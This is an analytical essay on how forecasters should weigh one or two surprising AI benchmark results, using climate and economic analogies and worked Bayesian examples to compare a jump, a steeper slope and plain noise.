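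By August the project relied less on time horizons and gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that this speed-up, measured as the gain over working without AI, had doubled about every two months. But the last survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was well above trend. The project therefore treated the model as if it had arrived when the old trend would have reached its score, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. This adjustment sensibly uses a surprising result without letting its early arrival determine the estimated rate of progress.

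The project's changes of direction don't mean its forecasters were careless. They published their reasons, so outsiders can separate the effect of new data from that of new modelling. Without that breakdown, a reader might have taken the longer timelines of 2025 as evidence that AI progress had slowed.

### The cost of moving too little

A forecaster who ignores every surprise avoids false alarms but can fall far behind actual progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) predicted results on three AI benchmarks and when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

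The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared experts' and superforecasters' predictions about AI progress with what happened. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Benchmark results in 2026 suggest that the median expert in the institute's later surveys was still substantially underestimating progress.

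These results show that cautious forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. A superforecaster who gave a gold medal by 2025 a 2.3% chance was putting the odds against it at about 42 to 1. The results don't show whether the mistake was discounting the latest data points, because forecasters could also have underestimated progress by ignoring the whole trend. The four questions are also related, so they are not four independent tests.

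In July 2022, Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050. By January 2024 it was 2038, and by December 2024 it was 2032. Nobody knows yet which date is closest, but by his own later judgement he had moved too little in 2022.

Participants in the survey for 2025 forecast benchmark scores more accurately, but they still missed badly on some questions. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, was 62%, and the best model scored 82%. Their median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

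Epoch AI traces part of the revenue error to an outdated starting figure, but correcting it still leaves a large gap. Many forecasters assumed revenue would keep growing two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the right starting point. Actual revenue grew about 4.8 times. Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so even people who expect rapid AI progress can underestimate it.

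### The warming slowdown and the warming surge

Climate scientists have debated late changes in slope for longer than AI forecasters have. After the very hot year of 1998, global temperature seemed to rise more slowly for over a decade. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, tested for this slowdown and found no significant change in the rate of warming. The data fitted a steady trend since the 1970s, with ordinary variation from year to year. They also found that the record heat of 2014, 2015 and 2016 was not in itself evidence that warming had accelerated.

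They criticised analysts for choosing a starting year after looking at the data. As a rough calculation, suppose that warming runs at 0.18 °C a decade, that individual years typically fall about 0.1 °C above or below that trend, and that 1998 was 0.2 °C above it. The slope of a line fitted to the 15 years from 1998 then has a standard error of 0.06 °C a decade, a third of the true slope. The hot first year alone lowers the fitted slope by 0.05 °C a decade.

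After the record temperatures of 2023, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) searched for a recent surge in warming in four temperature series going back to 1850. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* reports that most of the series show no change in the warming rate since the 1970s. The paper also calculates that the warming rate would have to increase by at least 55% for the method to detect the change, so a smaller acceleration could be real and still go undetected.

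In *Global Warming has Accelerated Significantly* (2025), Foster and Rahmstorf then reduced the noise by estimating the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output, and subtracting them. The adjusted temperatures rose significantly faster after 2015 than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945.

If that result is right, the acceleration had probably begun before the 2017 paper found no evidence of it. The paper's conclusion was still sound, because the unadjusted data available at the time were not enough to establish a change. Strong evidence took about ten years to arrive.

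### How economists revise the end of a trend

Economists regularly have to estimate a trend at its latest point. Central banks want to know the output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its trend, because a large positive gap can signal coming inflation. But this quarter's trend depends partly on what the economy does in later quarters.

Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, applied several common methods of estimating the output gap to US data as they stood at each past date, then compared the results with estimates that used later data. The revisions were about as large as the output gaps themselves and persisted for long periods. The real-time estimates were especially poor around turning points in the economy.

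Orphanides and van Norden found that estimates were revised mainly because later results changed the estimated trend, not because statistical agencies corrected their early figures. When they took the final, corrected figures and cut them off at each past date, most of the revisions remained, so most would have happened even with perfect measurements. Adding information about inflation did not make the estimates more reliable.

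AI forecasters can run the same check by refitting the trend at each past release date, using today's scores only for the models released by then. Anthropic did this for its own index in April 2026 but published no figures. The results would show how often a change in slope that looked convincing on release day disappeared after a few more models came out.

### What carries over to AI

The problem with choosing a starting date applies fully to AI benchmark trends, because it comes from the arithmetic of fitting lines. The problem at turning points applies too. In Epoch's scores, progress looked slowest over the year to March 2024, just before it sped up.

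But changes in AI progress can be much larger relative to the scatter. In Epoch's data, the 2024 acceleration added about 7 points a year, roughly twice the 3 points that typically separate a result from the fitted line. In the climate example, the smallest detectable surge adds only about 0.01 °C a year, a tenth of the scatter. AI forecasters can therefore reasonably hope to confirm a large acceleration in a year or two instead of ten.

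AI forecasters have a harder time identifying noise than climate scientists, who can measure El Niño separately and subtract its estimated effect. Forecasters have no comparable measure of how well a new model happens to suit a benchmark, so they have to retest the model on different tasks. They also can't assume that the cause of progress stays as steady as the build-up of greenhouse gases. A few companies can change their training methods within months, as they did in 2024, so a long record of steady growth is weaker evidence against a sudden change.

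The output gap also differs from AI benchmark results because an economy running well above its trend usually falls back towards it, whereas a record AI score stands because the model remains available. A false acceleration in AI progress therefore takes longer to spot.

By a rough count, three of the six clearest changes in slope lasted. The acceleration of 2024 lasted, Anthropic's bend of April 2026 lasted at least in part, and later work supports the warming surge. The standstill before April 2024, the slower pace of summer 2025 and the warming slowdown after 1998 did not last. The cyber trend is too recent to count.

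These six cases don't give a forecaster a reliable base rate. Even if they were independent and drawn at random, a 95% interval for the share of late changes that last would run from 12% to 88%. They were not drawn at random, because researchers write about changes that were large, controversial or confirmed by later data, and few people record a bend that vanished with the next model. Epoch also found the 2024 breakpoint by searching for the date that fitted best. A fair base rate would have to include every release that landed well above or below its trend.

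## How far should a forecaster move on one or two new results?

A forecaster without a reliable base rate can still start from rough probabilities and revise them as results arrive. Once retesting has ruled out a change in the measurement, three hypotheses remain: the trend is unchanged and the score differs from it only by noise, the level jumped once, or the slope has changed permanently.

### Updating on one result

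In an illustrative example, a capability index has been rising 14 points a year, and a new model scores 5.8 points above the trend line. The total noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which includes the scatter of models around the trend, the error in this model's score and the uncertainty about the line.

Each hypothesis predicts how far above the old line the score should be:

- With no change, the prediction is 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5.
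- With a one-off jump, the size of the jump is unknown. The forecaster gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Adding the noise gives a standard deviation of √(2.5² + 5²), or 5.6.
- If the slope doubled two months (0.17 years) ago, the prediction is 14 × 0.17, or 2.4, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

The likelihood of a hypothesis measures how strongly it predicted the actual score. For a score d points above the line, a prediction m and a standard deviation s, it is

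L = e^(−(d − m)²/(2s²)) / (s√(2π))

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the forecaster starts with 80% on no change and 10% on each of the others:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 0.0108 | 0.0087 | 45% |
| One-off jump | 10% | 0.0417 | 0.0042 | 22% |
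| Doubled slope | 10% | 0.0626 | 0.0063 | 33% |

The expected slope is 0.67 × 14 + 0.33 × 28, or 18.6 points a year. A forecaster who assumed the slope had doubled would use 28, and one who drew a line from the old trend's value two months ago to the new score would get 48.

The doubled slope predicted only 2.4 points, but it gets more support than the jump because the jump hypothesis spreads its probability over a wide range of scores, including many below the line, which leaves less for any one score. Since the record in a frontier series can't fall, a forecaster could reasonably allow only upward jumps. With that restriction, the updated probabilities are 37%, 35% and 27%, and the expected slope is 17.8.

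The expected slope of 18.6 is a weighted average of 14 and 28, and the forecaster doesn't think a slope of 18.6 is likely. A forecast for one year ahead is better if it keeps the hypotheses separate. In a year, the best score should be on the old line if nothing has changed, 4.6 points above it after a jump, and 16.4 points above it if the slope has doubled. The estimated jump is smaller than the 5.8-point surprise because part of that surprise was probably noise. The weighted average of the three forecasts is 6.4 points above the line, but a plan that works only near that average could fail in all three cases.

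### How much do the assumptions matter?

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The priors are in the same order as the hypotheses.

| Assumption changed | No change | Jump | New slope | Expected slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 22% | 33% | 18.6 |
| Priors of 90, 5 and 5% | 65% | 14% | 21% | 16.9 |
| Priors of 60, 10 and 30% | 22% | 14% | 64% | 22.9 |
| Priors of 60, 30 and 10% | 26% | 49% | 25% | 17.5 |
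| Noise of 1.5 points | 2% | 66% | 32% | 18.4 |
| Noise of 4 points | 72% | 11% | 18% | 16.5 |
| Slope doubled one month ago | 56% | 27% | 18% | 16.5 |
| Slope doubled four months ago | 32% | 15% | 53% | 21.4 |
| Slope rose by 40% | 57% | 27% | 16% | 14.9 |
| Slope tripled | 32% | 15% | 53% | 28.9 |

Better measurement changes the expected slope surprisingly little. Reducing the noise from 2.5 points to 1.5 almost rules out an unchanged trend, but most of the probability taken from that explanation goes to the jump. The forecaster becomes much surer that something changed, but still doesn't know whether the change will continue.

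A greater weakness, shown in the last two rows, is that one result can't set an upper limit on the new slope. Two months is so short that even a doubled slope explains less than half of the surprise, and a tripled slope fits the score better. A forecaster who chooses the slope ratio after seeing the score will therefore choose one that is too large. Past changes give some guidance. Epoch AI found 2024 accelerations of 90% on its own index and 40% on the time horizon, so a doubling is slightly more than the larger of the two.

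### What a second result adds

A second result helps most when it comes well after the first. Suppose another model arrives half a year later, with the same noise and an independent error. On the original assumptions, no change predicts a score on the old line, the jump predicts 4.6 points above it, and the doubled slope predicts 9.4. Three possible scores give very different updates:

| Second score, points above the old line | No change | Jump | New slope | Expected slope |
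|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | Under 1% | 14.0 |
| 5 | 21% | 55% | 24% | 17.4 |
| 10 | Under 1% | 12% | 87% | 26.2 |

A second score of 5 makes a lasting change of slope less likely, even though it is still well above the old trend. If the slope had doubled, the lead over the old trend should have been larger by then.

An earlier second result is much less useful. Two months after the first result, the jump and the doubled slope predict the same score. Their predictions then diverge by 14 points a year, and the gap takes nearly eight months to reach twice the typical error in predicting a second score after a jump. If a second result three months after the first is 6 points above the line, the probability of no change falls to 5%, but the odds of a new slope against a jump rise only from 1.5:1 to 2.2:1.

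Shared errors make the second result even less useful. If the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 and the first score is 5.8 points above the trend line, we should expect the second to be about 4.6 points above it even if the trend hasn't changed. The jump predicts the same score.

### Combining several fits

A forecaster can average over several curves instead of choosing one. The three-hypothesis update averages over models this way, and the same method works with more curves. The weights can come from Bayes' rule or from how well each curve predicted past results. With few results, equal weights are often safer, because estimated weights contain errors. Averaging suits Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, since several of them predicted almost equally well. If one of the curves reaches infinity, the forecaster should average the probabilities of reaching a level by a given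 date, because the average of the levels would be infinite.

The set of curves should include one with both a jump and a new slope. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart of Anthropic's progress from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A line that jumps at Claude Mythos Preview and then rises 1.63 times as fast as before matched the scores quite well. If the slope changes ten weeks after an early version of the model became available, the ratio is 1.69. Both ratios are below the 1.9 from a line without a jump. The fits leave out the smaller Sonnet models and use few data points, so they don't disprove the higher ratio, but they show how much of it depends on assuming there was no jump.

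Shrinkage is a simpler way to compromise. It moves the newly estimated slope part of the way back towards the old one:

slope = w × new + (1 − w) × old, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the new slope, and τ is the typical size of a real change in slope. A badly measured slope has a large s, so it gets little weight.

In the example, the raw new slope is 48 points a year, with a standard error of 2.5/0.17, or 14.7. If τ is 7, about the size of the 2024 change, the raw slope gets a weight of 0.18 and the shrunk slope is 20.3. If τ is 3, the shrunk slope is 15.4. A second score 10 points above the line half a year later makes the raw slope 30.1 and its standard error 3.6. With τ at 7, the weight rises to 0.79 and the shrunk slope is 26.7, close to the 26.2 from the three-hypothesis update. Shrinkage is easy to calculate, but it treats the whole surprise as a change of slope,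 so a forecaster who suspects a jump should shrink further.

A damped trend keeps the new slope at first but lets it fade:

forecast after h periods = current level + b(φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

The slope per period is b, and φ is a number slightly below 1. If φ is 0.9 per quarter, the total future rise approaches but never exceeds nine quarters' worth of progress at slope b.

The best evidence on averaging and damping comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run since the early 1980s. Entrants forecast many real series, and the organisers compare the forecasts with values they had held back. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods combined several forecasts. In both M3 and M4, exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight, was more accurate on average with a damped trend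 than with an undamped one.

The evidence for combining forecasts probably carries over to AI, because different methods tend to make different errors. The evidence for damping is less relevant, because many of the series studied described businesses and economies, where fast growth often fades. The AI frontier has not behaved like that recently. In Epoch AI's September data, a line fitted to the first six record-setting reasoning models, up to GPT-5, rises 14 points a year. Extending that line to June 2026 predicts a score of 162, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Damping the line by 0.9 per quarter predicts just under 160.

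Damping only the extra slope makes more sense. In the example, a doubled slope adds 3.5 points per quarter to the old rate. If this extra rate shrinks to 80% of its previous value each quarter, it adds 8.3 points in the first year instead of the 14 it would add without damping, and never more than 14 in total. Progress then returns to the old slope at a higher level, much as it would after a jump.

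Damping the extra slope makes sense when one model line is catching up with another. On dprkay's chart, Anthropic's Opus models rise by 34.8 points a year and the stronger Mythos models by 27 to 29. These rates can't both last, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that the Opus models may be learning from Mythos outputs, which would explain part of their faster rise.

### Using evidence about the cause

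If forecasters know what caused a new result, they should adjust their priors to reflect it. A single unusually large training run makes a jump more likely, while a method the developer can reuse with each model, such as using AI to speed up research, makes a lasting change of slope more likely. In the earlier table, moving 20 points of prior probability from no change to the new slope raised the expected slope to 22.9, and moving them to the jump instead lowered it to 17.5.

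A proposed cause of a new result has to fit the result's timing. dprkay points out that researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and that their improvements then need time to appear in the next one. dprkay guesses that this takes three to six months for improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Data on inputs can help distinguish a jump from a new slope. METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, but dprkay notes that a jump may still be possible. Figures for the compute used for each model would help settle the question.

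How a forecaster interprets one or two new results can shift the forecast by years. Globaia, which charts AI progress, reports that writers at the publication Scheme think the data fit a one-time jump as well as they fit a self-reinforcing loop. If one bigger training run caused the jump and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, those writers expect superintelligence around 2030 rather than 2027.

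Inputs also limit how long a faster trend can last. dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that heavy users among its researchers doubled their spending on AI between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. At that rate, their spending would pass $100,000 a day by the end of the year. If the faster progress depends on this spending, the extra slope should fade unless AI gets cheaper or much more efficient. Such a limit gives a forecaster a better reason to damp the extra slope than the M competitions do.

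Other benchmarks mainly help a forecaster judge whether a result is noise. Suppose the 2.5 points of noise come from 2 points of measurement error and 1.5 points of real scatter between models. If an equally good and independent benchmark also puts the new model 5.8 points above trend, the probability of no change falls from 45% to 25%. The probability of the jump rises to 35% and that of the doubled slope to 41%, which brings the two closer to equally likely.

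Other developers' models are better evidence about the industry, but including them doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. According to Globaia, METR thought the lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers' models would be closer to the truth if Anthropic had been behind in 2025, but too low if other companies had fitted their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

### Why waiting has a cost

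Waiting for more results improves the estimate but uses up time to prepare, and there is less of that time if the trend has sped up. Suppose a dangerous level of capability lies 28 points above the old line's current value. Models reach it in 24 months at the old slope, or in 11 if the slope doubled two months ago. If a forecaster waits six months for a second result, 18 months remain in the first case and 5 in the second. Preparations that take nine months could still be finished in time at the old slope, but not at the doubled one.

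A simple rule is to prepare now if

probability of the faster trend × loss from being late > cost of preparing

At the example's 33% probability, preparing now is worthwhile if being late would cost more than about three times as much as preparing. The forecaster should still report 33%, however large the losses would be. Raising the probability to encourage caution confuses the forecast with the decision and makes the next update harder to interpret.

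A single surprising result can justify preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as building harder tests, tracking progress more often and drafting emergency plans. A costly step that is hard to undo, such as a long halt to development, needs a higher probability of harm or a much larger possible loss. Waiting for the next result before deciding on such a step makes sense only if that result could change the decision and will arrive in time.

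Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the most urgent version of this argument. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A slope that has doubled and stays there would give two years of progress at the old rate in 2027, while Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five if each gain speeds up the next. METR's findings can't yet distinguish these two cases, but a planner who waits until they can may have lost most of the available time.

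Recent forecasts also show the risk of giving a faster trend too little probability. In August 2026, according to Globaia, even the AI Futures Project forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance to progress as fast as METR reported in November. All six of the project's forecasters then changed their forecasts to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their update relies heavily on one assessment of one company, and they call their analysis highly preliminary. But a forecaster who had kept 10% or 20% on a faster trend would have needed a smaller correction and could have started preparing earlier.

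### A procedure for the next surprise

When a new model lands far above or below the trend, a forecaster can work through these steps in order:

1. Check the measurement. Compare scores from the same edition of the index, the same harness and the same scoring rules, and look for a retest on other tasks.
2. Refit the trend without the new result, and measure the surprise from that line.
3. Vary the window and the scale. If the bend appears in only one version, limit the claim to that version.
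4. Calculate the prediction interval for the new date. Widen it if the strongest models have larger errors than earlier ones.
5. Write down the priors, and what each hypothesis predicts for the next results. Include a date by which a lasting change of slope should be visible.
6. Update in part, using the three hypotheses, shrinkage or an average of several curves. Report the probability of each hypothesis as well as the expected slope.
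7. When the next result arrives, compare it with the predictions from step 5 before fitting anything new.

Writing the predictions down is the easiest step to skip. Without a written record, a forecaster who expects acceleration can count any score above the old trend line as confirmation, even one that is better evidence for a jump.

### Claude Fable 5.2 as an example

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the two models on 9 November. Globaia's chart, which uses Epoch's data, puts Fable 5.2 at 174 on the ECI. Epoch had put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September, so the record rose 7 points in about two months. Those two scores alone give a slope of 38 points a year.

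The two scores may not be on exactly the same scale, because Epoch AI fits all models together and their scores can change whenever it adds data. Epoch's September table gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 126.2, while Globaia's chart shows 122. The chart may show another version of GPT-4, which scored 121.9 in September. Epoch fixes the scale only at 130 and 150, so a refit that lowers scores below 130 could also raise scores above 150. The forecaster should first take both scores from the same edition of Epoch's own table.

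A line fitted to Epoch's 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June, plus Astra, rises 14.5 points a year and predicts a score of 168.4 for 9 November, with a 95% prediction interval of 165.4 to 171.4. If both scores hold up, Fable 5.2 is 5.6 points above the trend, or about four and a half months ahead, and 2.6 points above the interval. Including it in the fit raises the slope to 15.6 points a year. A change of scale as large as the apparent one in GPT-4's score would be enough to bring Fable 5.2 back inside the interval.

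A second index supports a smaller lead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65. But thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting, and at a lower one ties the other leading models at 62. Globaia adds that the index's latest version re-scored only the newest models, so the index can't show whether any of them is above a long-run trend.

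With the same priors and noise as in the illustrative example, and assuming any doubling of the slope began at Astra's release, the probabilities are 47% for no change, 19% for a jump and 34% for a doubled slope. Past record-setters were closer to the line than the example's noise of 2.5 points implies. With noise of 1.4 points, the probabilities become 1% for no change, 60% for a jump and 39% for a doubled slope. The higher noise is the safer assumption, because Epoch's 90% interval for the earlier Fable 5 was more than 6 points wide. The expected slope is about 19 points a year in both cases.

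METR's November findings are a reason to put more prior weight on a faster slope at Anthropic, but they may already include an early version of Fable 5.2. dprkay suspects that the newest unreleased model METR assessed belonged to the Mythos line. If that model was an early Fable 5.2, the forecaster should not count the same high score twice.

In early May 2027, half a year after the release, the best score should be about 176 if the old trend holds, 180 if there was a jump, and 186 if the slope doubled in September. If Fable 5.2's score was noise, the next record should not come until about the end of March, when the old trend reaches 174. A forecaster can write these numbers down now, use a slope of about 19 in the meantime, and give the doubled slope a probability of about one in three.
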